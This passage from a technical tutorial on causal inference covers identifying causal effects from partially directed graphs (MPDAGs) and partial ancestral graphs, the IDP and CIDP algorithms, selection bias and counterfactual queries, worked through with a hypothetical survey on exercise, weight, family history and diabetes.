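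A path is proper if only its first variable is one that the query sets. This matters when a query sets several variables at once. If we set both exercise (X) and weight (Z), the path X—Z→Y is not proper, because it runs through weight. Exercise can't affect weight when we are setting weight ourselves.

### Why the first edge has to have a direction

A path can start with the undirected edge X—V and then follow arrows from V to Y. If the first edge is really X→V, setting X changes V, which changes Y. If it is really V→X, setting X does not affect Y along this path. We cannot determine the edge's direction from the data.

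Perković proves this in *Supplement to Identifying causal effects in maximally oriented partially directed acyclic graphs*. If any proper possibly causal path from X to Y starts with an undirected edge, then for at least one such path the graph allows both a DAG in which every arrow on the path points toward Y and a DAG in which only the first arrow on the path is reversed. Perković builds a linear model with normally distributed noise and sets every effect off the path to zero. The same distribution fits both DAGs, because reversing the first arrow only turns a chain into a fork.

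For the path X—Z→Y, let every variable have mean 0 and variance 1, and let both edges have a coefficient of 0.5. Setting X to 1 raises the expected value of Y to 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 if X causes Z, but leaves it at 0 if Z causes X, so the effect of X on Y is not identified.

An undirected edge later on the path does not cause this problem. Suppose the path is X→A—B→Y. If X and B were not adjacent, the graph would already contain A→B, because the opposite arrow would create a new unshielded collider at A. So X and B must be adjacent. If the edge between them were undirected, the path X—B→Y would violate the criterion. If it were B→X, it would create a cycle whenever A—B is directed as A→B, which the graph allows. The edge must therefore be X→B, which makes X a parent of both A and B. We then need only the joint probability P(a, b | x), which is the same whichever way A—B is directed.

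### The formula

The general formula applies this idea to the whole graph. It treats variables joined by undirected edges as a single block:

P(y | do(x)) = Σ ∏ P(b_i | pa(b_i)).

Each b_i is a set of values for one block, pa(b_i) are the values of the block's parents, and the sum runs over every variable in the blocks except the outcome. To apply the formula:

1. Delete the variables that the query sets. Keep the outcome and every variable with a path of arrows to it in what remains.
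2. Put two of the kept variables in the same block if a path of undirected edges links them in the original graph, even if the path runs through variables that step 1 removed.
3. Order the blocks so that every arrow between them points forwards.
4. For each block, take the joint probability of its variables given their parents outside the block. Where a parent is a variable that the query sets, use the value to which the query sets it.
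5. Multiply these probabilities and sum over everything except the outcome.

Perković gives an algorithm for step 3 that orders the blocks from last to first. It finds a block whose edges to the other blocks all point into it, puts that block last, and repeats with the remaining blocks. It can always find such a block, because if an outside variable is a parent of one member of a block of the full graph, it is a parent of all of them. A cycle of arrows between blocks would therefore imply a cycle between single variables, which the graph cannot contain. If every edge has a direction, each block is a single variable, and the formula becomes the truncated factorisation.

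The proof uses the do-calculus. The chain rule of probability splits the distribution after the intervention into one factor per block, each conditional on all earlier blocks and on do(x). Rule 1 drops the earlier variables that are not parents of the block. Rule 3 drops interventions on variables that are not its parents, and rule 2 turns the remaining interventions into observations. When the criterion holds, these steps are valid in every DAG the graph represents, so the same formula holds in all of them.

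No step adds an intervention, whereas the front-door derivation had to add one on tar. Perković considers this an advantage because some researchers doubt that every variable in a graph can be intervened on.

### Putting questions to the survey

The survey's graph has the arrows X→Y, Z→Y and W→Y and the undirected edge X—Z.

**Family history on diabetes.** The only path from W to Y is the arrow W→Y, so the effect is identified. After deleting W, the kept variables are X, Z and Y, with X and Z in one block and Y in another. The first block has no parents, and the formula is

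P(y | do(w)) = Σ P(x, z) P(y | x, z, w), summed over x and z.

With a family history, the risk is 0.1 × 0.25 + 0.4 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.55 + 0.1 × 0.45 = 0.35. Without one, it is 0.1 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.45 + 0.1 × 0.35 = 0.25. The effect is +0.10. The undirected edge lies inside a block, and the shares P(x, z) come directly from the table.

If the query sets both exercise (X) and weight (Z), the proper possibly causal paths are X→Y and Z→Y, and both start with arrows. Only W and Y remain, so the formula is Σ P(w) P(y | x, z, w), summed over w. If everyone exercised and nobody was overweight, the risk would be 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.10. If nobody exercised and everyone was overweight, it would be 0.5 × 0.45 + 0.5 × 0.55 = 0.50.

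Diabetes (Y) has no effect on exercise (X). Every path from Y starts against an arrow, so none is possibly causal, and the formula reduces to P(x | do(y)) = P(x). Half the population would exercise whether everyone or no one had diabetes. The raw association is nevertheless strong, as about 27 per cent of people with diabetes exercise, compared with 60 per cent of people without it.

**Exercise on diabetes.** The path X—Z→Y is possibly causal and starts with an undirected edge, so the effect is not identified.

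**Weight on diabetes.** The path Z—X→Y has the same fault, and this effect isn't identified either.

The effect of exercise has the two answers found earlier, and the effect of weight also depends on the direction of X—Z:

| | If weight affects exercise (Z→X) | If exercise affects weight (X→Z) |
|---|---|---|
| Risk if everyone exercised | 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.25 | 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.16 |
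| Risk if nobody exercised | 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.35 | 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.44 |
| Total effect of exercise | −0.10 | −0.28 |
| Risk if everyone was overweight | 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.48 | 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.45 |
| Risk if nobody was overweight | 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.12 | 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.15 |
| Total effect of being overweight | +0.36 | +0.30 |

Being overweight adds 0.30 to the risk directly. If it also discourages exercise, the share of people who exercise falls by 0.6, which adds another 0.06 to the risk.

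A failed test also shows us an edge whose direction we need to know. Guo and Perković (2020), in *Minimal Enumeration of All Possible Total Effects in a Markov Equivalence Class*, prove that the effect stays unidentified as long as the first edge of a shortest path that violates the criterion has no direction. In the survey, this edge is X—Z for both queries.

### Comparison with adjustment

Most researchers estimate effects by adjustment, so it is natural to ask whether some set of variables will do as an adjustment set in every DAG the graph allows. The generalised adjustment criterion, which Perković and colleagues extended to all MPDAGs in 2017, answers this. A set of variables is a valid adjustment set exactly when:

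- every proper possibly causal path from X to Y starts with a directed edge;
- the set contains nothing that might be an effect of a variable on such a path, counting Y and the variables on the path themselves but not X;
- the set blocks every proper non-causal path from X to Y on which each intermediate variable is definitely a collider or definitely not one.

In the third condition, B is definitely not a collider in A—B—C if A and C are not adjacent, because the graph would otherwise show arrowheads pointing into B. There is no need to try every possible set, because Perković and colleagues show that if any set works, so does the set of all variables that might be causes of X or Y, excluding X, Y and whatever the second condition forbids.

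The first condition is Perković's criterion again. The other two can fail even when the first holds, so adjustment is sufficient for identification but not necessary. For example, no adjustment set exists for the effect of diabetes on exercise, although that effect is plainly zero. The arrow from exercise to diabetes is a non-causal path from diabetes to exercise, and it has no intermediate variable to adjust for.

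For a single X and a single Y, this is the only kind of identified effect that adjustment cannot compute. Perković proves that unless Y is a parent of X, the effect is identified exactly when an adjustment set exists, and that in that case the known parents of X form such a set. Family history has no parents in the survey, so its effect is the raw difference in risk, 0.35 − 0.25 = 0.10.

With several treatments or outcomes, adjustment can also fail for effects that are not zero. Suppose we learn that weight affects exercise, and ask what share of people would be both overweight and diabetic if everyone exercised. We need to adjust for weight because it is a common cause of exercise and diabetes, but we can't because it is also part of the outcome. The formula still gives the share as P(z) P(y | x, z) = 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20, where x is exercising, y is being diabetic and z is being overweight.

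Treatments given in stages raise a similar problem. Suppose a doctor gives a first treatment, runs a blood test, and uses the result to decide on a second treatment. The first treatment affects the test result, and the test result also reflects something that matters for recovery. If we leave the test out, it confounds the second treatment. If we adjust for it, we remove the part of the first treatment's effect that passes through it. Perković gives a DAG with this structure, and the formula handles it by averaging over the test results that the first treatment would produce:

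P(y | do(x₁, x₂)) = Σ P(y | x₁, x₂, v) P(v | x₁), summed over v.

In a linear model, let α, β and γ be the coefficients in a regression of recovery on the first treatment, the second treatment and the test result, respectively. Let δ be the effect of the first treatment on the test result. The first treatment's effect is then α + γδ, and the second's is β. No single adjusted regression gives both effects, so estimating them requires two.

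Perković and colleagues tested how often undirected edges prevent an effect from being identified. They generated 20,000 random DAGs with between 20 and 100 variables and converted each to its CPDAG. In each graph, they picked a treatment at random and an outcome that was connected to it but was not one of its parents. Adjustment identified about 90 per cent of all effects and about 70 per cent of the nonzero ones. Because no outcome was a parent of its treatment, no other method could have identified more from the graph and the data alone. These figures are probably optimistic for real studies, because each CPDAG came from a known DAG and so contained no errors.

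### Effects within subgroups

A doctor may want to know the effect of exercise among people with a family history of diabetes, which is P(y | do(x), w) in the survey. LaPlante and Perković (2025), in *Identifying Conditional Causal Effects in MPDAGs*, prove that if X cannot affect the variables that define a subgroup, the effect within it is identified exactly when the original path condition holds. Exercise cannot affect family history, so looking only at people with a family history does not make the effect identifiable. Exercise lowers their risk from 0.40 to 0.30 if weight affects exercise, and from 0.49 to 0.21 if exercise affects weight.

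When the condition does hold, we can often estimate the effect by adjusting within the subgroup. LaPlante and Perković (2023), in *Conditional Adjustment in a Markov Equivalence Class*, give the example of a treatment and an outcome that both depend on age and smoking. A researcher who wants the effect at a given age has to adjust for smoking, and should weight smokers and non-smokers by their shares at that age rather than in the whole population. If z defines the subgroup and s is the adjustment set,

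P(y | do(x), z) = Σ P(y | x, z, s) P(s | z), summed over s.

The rules for choosing s are those of the generalised adjustment criterion, except that s and z together have to block the non-causal paths. The criterion covers only subgroups defined by variables that the treatment cannot affect.

Weight is a harder case, because exercise may affect it. For such subgroups, LaPlante and Perković's 2025 paper provides a version of the do-calculus that works directly on MPDAGs. Its rules look like Pearl's, but we check d-separation in the partly directed graph, deleting only the known arrows and leaving the undirected edges in place. To apply rule 2 to the survey, we delete the arrow X→Y. The only remaining path from X to Y is X—Z→Y, where Z is not a collider, so conditioning on Z blocks it. Then

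P(y | do(x), z) = P(y | x, z).

So the effect of exercise given weight is identified, even though the total effect is not. The effect given weight is 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.10 for people who are overweight and 0.1 − 0.2 = −0.10 for everyone else.

The meaning of this result depends on the direction of the edge between weight and exercise. If weight affects exercise, making overweight people exercise would lower their risk by 0.10. If exercise affects weight, the intervention changes who is overweight. The risk of 0.4 then applies to the 20 per cent who would be overweight if everyone exercised, and the risk of 0.5 to the 80 per cent who would be overweight if nobody did. The difference is still −0.10, but it compares two different groups and leaves out the benefit of losing weight. In this case, the effect of exercise on people who are overweight now is a counterfactual query.

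The calculation does show exactly what the survey lacks. The total effect depends on

P(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | x, z) P(z | do(x)), summed over z,

and the first factor is known. The second is not. If everyone exercised, either 50 or 20 per cent of people would be overweight, depending on the direction of X—Z.

As with a fully directed graph, restricting a query to a subgroup can also make it unanswerable. Suppose weight had no direct effect on diabetes, and being overweight and having diabetes both caused hospital admission. The total effect of exercise on diabetes would be identified, because X→Y would be the only possibly causal path, but the effect among people in hospital would not be. If exercise reduces weight, people who were made to exercise and still ended up in hospital are less likely to be there because of their weight, so diabetes is a more likely explanation. If weight affects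 exercise instead, we learn nothing about people's weight by making them exercise.

LaPlante and Perković prove this for a graph of the same shape, using two linear models that generate the same data. The treatment has no effect on the outcome in either model. Among cases where the variable corresponding to hospital admission equals 0, setting the treatment to 1 gives an expected outcome of −2/15 in one model and 0 in the other.

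An algorithm that combines these results is complete for effects within subgroups. It looks for a proper possibly causal path that starts with an undirected edge and leads from a treatment to the outcome or to a variable that defines the subgroup. When it finds one, it tries to use rule 2 to replace the intervention on that treatment with an observation. If rule 2 does not apply, the effect is not identified. Once no such paths remain, the block formula gives the joint distribution of the outcome and any subgroup variables that the treatment may affect. Dividing by the distribution of those subgroup variables gives the effect within the subgroup.

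### Why not test every DAG?

Comparing the answers from every DAG soon becomes impractical as the number of undirected edges grows. If undirected edges join every pair of p variables, the graph represents p! DAGs, one for each ordering of the variables, as Guo and Perković note. That is about 3.6 million DAGs for 10 variables and 2.4 quintillion for 20.

Real graphs usually have fewer undirected edges, but the problem also occurs in practice. *Polynomial-Time Algorithms for Counting and Sampling Markov Equivalent DAGs with Applications* (Wienöbst, Bannach and Liśkiewicz, 2022) describes an experiment in which Maathuis and colleagues ran a program that calculated an effect for every DAG in the class. With only 14 possible causes, at least one of the ten runs had not finished after 48 hours.

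Wienöbst and colleagues found a fast way to count the DAGs that a CPDAG represents and to sample them at random. If two sampled DAGs imply clearly different effects, the effect is not identified, but agreement among any number of samples does not prove that it is. With added background knowledge, even counting the DAGs is believed to be intractable in general.

Even with a complete list, different DAGs can call for different regressions that estimate the same effect, and in a finite sample their results will differ by chance. Guo and Perković give an example with seven DAGs but only three distinct effects. An analyst who ran a regression for each DAG could get seven different estimates and be unable to tell from them alone which differences reflected distinct effects and which were due to chance.

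## Testing a question when hidden common causes are possible

The tests for CPDAGs and MPDAGs assume that the survey measured every common cause of its variables. This is hard to believe for family history. Shared genes and eating habits, rather than a relative's diabetes itself, raise the risk of diabetes for the whole family, and the survey recorded neither genes nor eating habits.

Once we allow for hidden common causes, many more graphs fit the same independences. A partial ancestral graph (PAG) represents all of them in one diagram of the measured variables.

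### Reading a PAG

Each end of an edge in a PAG has one of three marks. On an edge between A and B, an arrowhead at A means that A does not cause B in any graph of the class. A tail at A means that A causes B in every graph, directly or through other variables. A circle at A means that A causes B in some of the graphs but not in others.

| Edge | Meaning |
|---|---|
| A → B | A causes B. A hidden variable may also affect both. |
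| A ↔ B | Neither causes the other, and a hidden variable affects both. |
| A ∘→ B | B does not cause A. Either A causes B, or a hidden variable affects both, or both are true. |
| A ∘–∘ B | A and B are linked, but the direction is open at both ends. |

The usual way to learn a PAG from data is the Fast Causal Inference (FCI) algorithm. It starts with an edge between every pair of variables and removes an edge when it finds that the two variables are independent given some set of the others. It then puts arrowheads on the unshielded colliders and applies rules that add every other arrowhead and tail that can be deduced. Any end still unmarked keeps its circle. *Relational Causal Discovery with Latent Confounders* (2025) calls a PAG "maximally informative" if every circle marks an end that is an arrowhead in some of the graphs the PAG represents and a tail in others.

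### What the survey loses

With perfect information about independences, FCI would return four edges for the survey: X ∘→ Y, Z ∘→ Y, W ∘→ Y and X ∘–∘ Z. The arrowheads at diabetes (Y) remain because family history (W) is independent of exercise (X) and weight (Z) until we condition on diabetes. But every edge into Y now has a circle at its other end.

This means that even the effect of family history is no longer identified. Suppose a hidden gene H is present in half the population, and people have a family history exactly when they carry it. If diabetes depends on the gene instead of on family history, its function becomes

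Y = 1 if U_Y < 0.15 − 0.1X + 0.3Z + 0.1H.

This model generates the same table as before, but the effect of family history is zero instead of +0.10.

The PAG also does not identify the effect on diabetes of setting exercise and weight together, or of exercise given weight, although the CPDAG identified both. Most of the remaining answers rule out causes. Diabetes does not affect exercise, weight or family history, and family history does not affect exercise or weight.

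### Visible edges

We can recover some effects if we can rule out a hidden common cause for a particular arrow. A directed edge A → B is called visible if no graph in the class has a hidden common cause of A and B. *Causal Identification under Markov equivalence* (Jaber, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2022) gives a small PAG with one visible edge, and we can reproduce it by adding one variable to the survey.

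Suppose the survey also records whether each person lives near a gym (G). In the survey data, living near a gym is associated with exercise but independent of weight and family history. It is also independent of diabetes given exercise and weight. The PAG then has the edges G ∘→ X, Z ∘→ X, X → Y, Z → Y and W ∘→ Y.

The edge from exercise to diabetes is visible. If a hidden attitude affected both, exercise would be a collider between the gym and the attitude, so conditioning on exercise would connect the gym to diabetes through the attitude. Without conditioning on exercise, the gym would be connected to diabetes through exercise itself. The gym and diabetes would be dependent either way, but in the data they are independent given exercise and weight.

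The edge Z → Y also has a tail, so weight causes diabetes in every graph of the class. But the edge is not visible, because some of these graphs have a hidden common cause of weight and diabetes. So an arrow in a PAG gives less information than an arrow in a CPDAG.

Jiji Zhang gives a simple graphical test for visibility. The edge A → B is visible if some variable C is not adjacent to B and has an edge to A with an arrowhead at A. It is also visible if such a C is connected to A through a chain of colliders, each collider is a parent of B, and the last edge has an arrowhead at A. Chen and Mooij extend the test to graphs that include variables set from outside.

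The gym variable also partly determines the direction of the edge between exercise and weight. The arrowhead at X in Z ∘→ X means that exercise does not affect weight. If exercise did affect weight, people who live near a gym would tend to weigh less, and we would need a second variable of the same kind, such as whether a person's employer pays for sports classes. If the two variables were independent, exercise would be an unshielded collider between them, and its edges to weight and to diabetes would both be visible. The total effect of exercise would then be the raw difference in risk, −0.28.

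Measuring more variables does not always help. In the smoking example, the front-door formula works because we know the graph, including details that independence tests cannot supply. No set of measured variables makes smoking and cancer independent, so a PAG always has an edge between them. That edge can't be visible, because the genotype is a hidden common cause of both. The effect of smoking therefore isn't identified from the PAG, however many other variables we measure, unless one of them captures the genotype.

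### A do-calculus for PAGs

Zhang published a version of the do-calculus for PAGs in 2007, and Jaber, Ribeiro and colleagues replaced it with a stronger one. Both keep the form of Pearl's three rules but change how we alter the graph and check separation.

To represent setting a variable A, we delete every edge with an arrowhead at A, as before. Removing the effects of A takes more care, because an arrow out of A may also stand for a hidden common cause:

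- Delete the visible edges out of A, since these represent only effects.
- Replace the other edges out of A with two-headed arrows. This removes the effect but keeps the possible hidden common cause.
- Leave edges with a circle at A as they are.

A set of variables separates two others if it blocks every definite-status path between them. A path has definite status if every intermediate variable on it is definitely a collider or definitely not one. A variable is definitely not a collider if one of its edges on the path has a tail at that variable, or if both edges have circles there and its two neighbours on the path are not adjacent. Blocking follows the d-separation rule, where a variable's descendants are only those reached from it along a path of arrows.

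With X, Y, Z and W again standing for any disjoint sets of variables, each rule allows the same step as Pearl's if X and W separate Y from Z in an altered graph:

- **Rule 1**, which drops the observation z, uses the graph altered for setting X.
- **Rule 2**, which exchanges do(z) for the observation z, uses the graph altered for setting X and for removing the effects of Z.
- **Rule 3**, which drops do(z), uses the graph altered for setting X and for setting those members of Z that are not possible ancestors of W. (We judge possible ancestry after deleting X from the graph altogether.)

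In the survey with the gym variable, two of these rules give the effect of exercise. For rule 2, we delete the visible edge X → Y. The only remaining path from exercise to diabetes is X ←∘ Z → Y, and weight blocks it, so P(y | do(x), z) = P(y | x, z). For rule 3, we delete the edges into exercise. Exercise then reaches weight only through the collider Y, so P(z | do(x)) = P(z). Together these give

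P(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | x, z) P(z), summed over z,

which is back-door adjustment for weight, and the effect is −0.10. In the original survey the first step fails, because the edge X ∘→ Y has a circle at X and stays in the graph.

### Why Zhang's rules miss valid equalities

Zhang's rules are correct, but they require us to block every path that might be open. Jaber, Ribeiro and colleagues give an example with four variables, here called A, B, C and D. Every pair except A and D has an edge with circles at both ends, and A and D are independent given B and C.

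The path A ∘–∘ B ∘–∘ C ∘–∘ D does not have definite status. B could be a collider on the path because A and C are adjacent, and C could be one because B and D are adjacent. If both were colliders, conditioning on them would open the path. The path therefore counts as a possible connection under Zhang's rules, and the rules do not apply.

But no graph in the class can have both colliders. If one did, A and D would be dependent given B and C, and every graph in the class implies that they are independent. Zhang's test misses this because it considers what each variable could be separately, without checking whether all of those possibilities can occur in the same graph. The new rules ignore the path. The two paths that do have definite status are A ∘–∘ B ∘–∘ D and A ∘–∘ C ∘–∘ D, and conditioning on B and C blocks both. So

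P(d | do(a), b, c) = P(d | a, b, c) = P(d | b, c),

and setting A makes no difference to D among cases with given values of B and C.

Another weakness of Zhang's version of rule 3 is that it can count a variable as a possible ancestor because of a path through a variable we are holding fixed. The rule determines possible ancestors after removing only the arrowheads into the fixed variables, so edges with circles remain. The new rule deletes the fixed variables first, since one variable cannot affect another through a variable whose value we have fixed.

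The new rules are atomically complete, which means that whenever a rule does not apply to the PAG, the corresponding rule of Pearl's fails in at least one graph of the class. Chen and Mooij point out that this does not guarantee that the calculus finds every identified effect, because a derivation usually takes several steps, and different steps may fail in different graphs.

### The algorithm

*Causal Identification under Markov Equivalence* (Jaber, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2019) gives an algorithm, IDP, that finds a formula without searching through derivations. It follows the same plan as the ID algorithm but has to work with less sharply defined groups of variables.

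A bucket is a set of variables linked by edges with circles at both ends, much like a block in an MPDAG. The algorithm never splits a bucket, because we can learn almost nothing from the data about causation inside it.

Two variables are in the same possible component if a path joins them on which every intermediate variable is a collider and no edge is visible. If two variables share a component of the ID algorithm in some graph of the class, they share a possible component in the PAG. Unlike true components, possible components can overlap. For example, A may share one with B, and B with C, although A and C do not share one.

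The region of a set of variables consists of everything in their possible components, together with the rest of any bucket that this touches.

The 2022 paper gives a simpler version of IDP, which works as follows:

1. Delete the variables that the query sets. Keep the outcome and its possible ancestors among the rest, and call these the target.
2. Start with all the variables and try to reduce them to the target. We can remove a bucket outside the target if its possible component contains none of its possible descendants, apart from members of the bucket itself. To remove it, divide the current distribution by the probability of the bucket given the variables that are not its possible descendants.
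3. If no bucket can go, split the target into the region of one of its buckets and the region of whatever is left. Solve both parts and their overlap separately. Multiply the answers for the two parts and divide by the answer for the overlap.
4. If neither removing nor splitting is possible, report failure.

Finally, sum over everything in the target except the outcome.

The 2019 paper works through a query that succeeds, using a PAG with two treatments, X₁ and X₂, and five outcomes, Y₁ to Y₅. The query is the joint distribution of all five outcomes when we set both treatments. The edges X₁ → Y₁ and X₂ → Y₂ are visible, and Y₄ and Y₅ form a bucket.

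At first the algorithm can't remove either treatment, because each may be linked to its own effect by a chain of hidden common causes running through other variables. So it splits the target. The possible component of Y₃ includes Y₂ and Y₄. Y₅ is in the same bucket as Y₄, so the region is {Y₂, Y₃, Y₄, Y₅}. The region for the remaining variable, Y₁, is {Y₁, Y₄, Y₅} because the edge Y₅ ∘→ Y₁ is not visible.

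Splitting makes the rest easy. In the first region we no longer need Y₁, so we sum it out. X₁ then has no possible effect left and can go too. That breaks the chain between X₂ and Y₂, and we can remove X₂ by conditioning on it, which leaves P(y₂, y₃, y₄, y₅ | x₂). The second region gives P(y₁, y₄, y₅ | x₁) in the same way, and the overlap gives P(y₄, y₅). The result is

P(y₁, …, y₅ | do(x₁, x₂)) = P(y₂, y₃, y₄, y₅ | x₂) P(y₁, y₄, y₅ | x₁) / P(y₄, y₅).

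We divide by P(y₄, y₅) because both regions contain that bucket and we would otherwise count it twice. No adjustment set gives this answer, and an algorithm that Jaber and colleagues published in 2018 also fails to find it.

In the survey with the gym variable, the query for the effect of weight on diabetes fails. The target is {G, X, W, Y}. We can't remove weight, because it shares a possible component with exercise and diabetes and may affect both. The algorithm therefore splits the target into {G, X} and {W, Y}, which do not overlap because the edge from exercise to diabetes is visible.

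For {W, Y}, the algorithm removes exercise and then the gym variable, leaving weight, family history and diabetes. It still can't remove weight because the edge Z → Y is not visible, and it can't split the target because W ∘→ Y is not visible, so it reports failure. It would also have failed on {G, X}, because we do not know whether weight affects exercise or a hidden variable affects both.

Three models that fit the PAG and the survey table give very different effects:

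| How the variables are related | Total effect of being overweight |
|---|---|
| Weight affects exercise and diabetes, with no hidden common causes | +0.36 |
| Weight affects diabetes, and a hidden variable affects weight and exercise | +0.30 |
| Weight affects diabetes only by discouraging exercise, and a hidden variable accounts for the rest of the association | +0.06 |

We could have predicted this failure without running the algorithm. Jaber and colleagues prove that an effect is not identified if any proper possibly causal path from the treatment to the outcome starts with an edge that is not visible. This is Perković's criterion for MPDAGs with "visible" in place of "directed". Passing the test guarantees identification in an MPDAG. In a PAG, identification can still fail, but only if two-headed arrows form a version of the hedge that makes the ID algorithm fail.

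### Effects within subgroups

The 2022 paper also gives a second algorithm, CIDP, for queries that combine interventions with observations. It is often enough to run IDP on the joint distribution of the outcome and the observed variables and then divide, but this misses some identified effects. In the example with A, B, C and D, after setting A, the distribution of D given B and C is identified even though the joint distribution of B, C and D isn't.

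CIDP therefore uses rule 2 to rewrite the query first. It looks for buckets in which only some members matter for the answer and tries to turn the interventions in those buckets into observations. If rule 2 doesn't allow this, the algorithm fails. Otherwise, it turns as many of the remaining observations as possible into interventions, one bucket at a time, and passes the new query to IDP.

One of the paper's examples asks for P(y | do(a, f), b, e). A and B share a bucket, so CIDP changes do(a) into the observation a. It also changes the observation e into do(e), but it must leave b as an observation because B and Y may have a hidden common cause. IDP then returns P(y | b, e, f) P(a, b). Dividing by P(a, b) gives the answer, P(y | b, e, f), so setting A does not affect Y within the subgroups defined by b and e.

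### What a failure proves

IDP is complete, which means that if it fails, the effect is unidentified in at least one graph in the class. Identification can also fail when the effect is identified in every graph but the answers differ, as with the effect of exercise in the survey's CPDAG. Jaber and colleagues prove that this never happens with PAGs, where an effect identified in every graph has the same answer in all of them. When the direction of an edge between exercise and weight is open, some graph in the class also has a hidden common cause that is enough to prevent identification.

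A failure does not prove that the effect is unidentified in the true graph. The true graph for the survey might contain no hidden common causes, and if we knew that, we could calculate the effect. Completeness also depends on having the right PAG. The proofs assume that we know every independence without error, which no finite sample allows.

The claim of completeness is less secure for effects within subgroups. Chen and Mooij observe that the 2022 paper relies on an apparently imprecise statement of the hedge criterion, for the reason Shpitser gave when he retracted his own version. The algorithm may still be complete, but its proof needs to be checked against the corrected criterion. The 2019 proof for total effects is not affected, because it constructs a hedge for the query itself.

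Even so, IDP and CIDP have become the standard tools. *Root Cause Analysis with Latent Confounders using Partial Ancestral Graphs* (2026) presents both as sound and complete. When an effect is not identified, it uses an algorithm by Bellot to compute bounds.

### Using a logic solver

In 2015, Hyttinen, Eberhardt and Järvisalo proposed a different approach that uses a Boolean satisfiability solver, a program that looks for a way to make a set of logical statements all true. Jaber and colleagues mention this approach but do not compare it with their own.

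We can treat each possible edge as a statement that is either true or false, and each independence or dependence in the data as a constraint on those statements. To check whether a rule of the do-calculus holds throughout the class, we can use a solver to search for a graph that meets all the constraints but violates the rule's condition. If no such graph exists, the rule is safe to use. This check doesn't require listing the graphs or summarising them in a PAG.

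This approach is flexible because it can use any knowledge that we can write as a logical constraint, even if no PAG can represent the set of graphs that satisfy it. For example, *Discovering Cyclic Causal Models with Latent Variables* (2013) describes an earlier procedure for learning graphs that allowed both hidden common causes and cycles, in which variables affect each other. The procedure combined ten overlapping experiments. In each experiment, every variable was equally likely to be set, observed without being set, or not measured.

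A solver can take a long time to run. The 2013 tests used random graphs with 5 to 12 variables, and the paper suggests that larger problems would need a more efficient search for the separations that the data do not determine. Solvers and computers have improved since then, but the number of possible graphs still grows very quickly with the number of variables. IDP avoids this problem by working on a single graph. A solver is therefore most useful for a small problem with unusual information, while IDP suits a PAG that comes straight from FCI.

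### Samples that are not representative

All of these results assume that the people in the data are a random sample of the population, but often they are not. If researchers had recruited the survey's participants at a clinic, people with diabetes would be more likely to take part, and so might people with other health problems. Selecting on a common effect makes its causes dependent, just as conditioning on a collider does.

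FCI can allow for selection into the sample, but the marks then mean something different. A tail at A on an edge between A and B means A causes B or affects who enters the sample. An arrowhead at A means A does neither. Edges with tails at both ends can also appear, for example when two otherwise unrelated variables both affect selection.

Chen and Mooij extend the calculus and IDP to such graphs. Every probability in their rules is conditional on being selected, and the rules use the distribution among selected people. Their algorithm, sIDP, reduces the query to a target, splits it into regions and removes buckets, much as IDP does. It is complete for total effects when the PAG represents a full equivalence class. They also give a version for effects within subgroups and prove its formulas correct, but do not settle whether it is complete.

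The answer holds for the people who would be in the sample if the intervention took place. Suppose the common-cause model is right and the clinic's sample included everyone with diabetes and half of everyone else. If everyone exercised, 25 per cent of the population would have diabetes, but people with diabetes would make up 40 per cent of the sample (0.25 / (0.25 + 0.375)). If nobody exercised, the figures would be 35 per cent and about 52 per cent. The effect in the sample would be about −0.12, compared with −0.10 in the population.

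These two samples would not contain the same people, since exercise would prevent diabetes in some people and so make them less likely to take part. So −0.12 is neither the effect on the whole population nor the effect on the people the clinic has already recruited. Chen and Mooij treat recovering the whole-population effect from selected data as a separate problem, which their algorithm does not solve.

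## Testing counterfactual questions

A counterfactual question can stay open even when we know every arrow and can run any trial we like. Let X and U be independent fair coins, and compare two models that share the graph X→Y:

- Model A: Y = U
- Model B: Y = X xor U, which is 1 when exactly one of X and U is 1

The two models generate the same data and give the same result for every intervention. P(Y=1 | do(x)) = 0.5 whatever the value of X, so a trial would find an average effect of zero in both. But changing X changes nobody's outcome in model A and everybody's in model B. So among people with X = 0 and Y = 1, the share who would have had Y = 0 if X had been 1 is zero in model A and 100 per cent in model B.

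### The causal hierarchy theorem

Gaps like this one are normal, by the causal hierarchy theorem, which Bareinboim and colleagues proved. A higher level of questions "collapses" to a lower one in a structural causal model M if every model that agrees with M on all the lower-level questions also agrees with it on all the higher-level ones. Under the theorem, the models in which any level collapses form a set of measure zero, so a model drawn at random from a continuous range of possibilities would have zero probability of containing a collapse.

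The theorem concerns whole levels rather than individual questions. For almost every model, at least one counterfactual question would stay open even if we ran every possible ordinary experiment, but the theorem doesn't identify which one, and many others may have answers. It also doesn't cover what we can work out once we assume a graph, which excludes many of the competing models. Yang and Bareinboim draw the practical lesson that to answer a question at one level, we need knowledge from that level or a higher one.

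A DAG contains some counterfactual knowledge if we read it as representing a structural model. For example, if there is no directed path from exercise to weight, then making people exercise changes no individual's weight. This is a stronger claim than that the average weight stays the same. The methods below rely on this reading.

### Putting several worlds in one graph

*What Counterfactuals Can Be Tested* (Shpitser and Pearl, 2007) represents a counterfactual query with a graph that contains one copy of the causal graph for the real world and one for each hypothetical world in the query. The copies share the same background variables because they describe the same people.

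Some variables then appear twice although they are the same variable. If weight affects exercise and not the reverse, a person's weight is the same whether or not we make them exercise, so we merge the two copies of weight, Z and Z(1). Without merging, we can miss an independence when we check d-separation, because conditioning on one copy may leave a path open through the other. We then keep only the variables in the query and their ancestors, which gives the counterfactual graph.

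### ID* and IDC*

The ID* algorithm takes a causal graph and a set of counterfactual events. It either expresses the events' joint probability in terms of interventional distributions or reports failure. It assumes we know the result of every possible ordinary experiment.

1. If the query sets a variable to one value and requires it to have another in the same world, the answer is zero. Drop any event that is true by definition, such as X being 1 after we set it to 1.
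2. Build the counterfactual graph. If the query gives two different values to variables that turn out to be the same, the answer is zero.
3. Divide the graph into components, as in the ID algorithm. Copies of a variable from different worlds belong to the same component, since they share a background variable. The answer is the product of the components' terms, summed over the variables that the query leaves out.
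4. Within each component, check the values that its variables receive from their direct causes. If one cause has to take two different values, or has to take one value while the component includes an observation of another, report failure. Otherwise, the term is an ordinary interventional probability.

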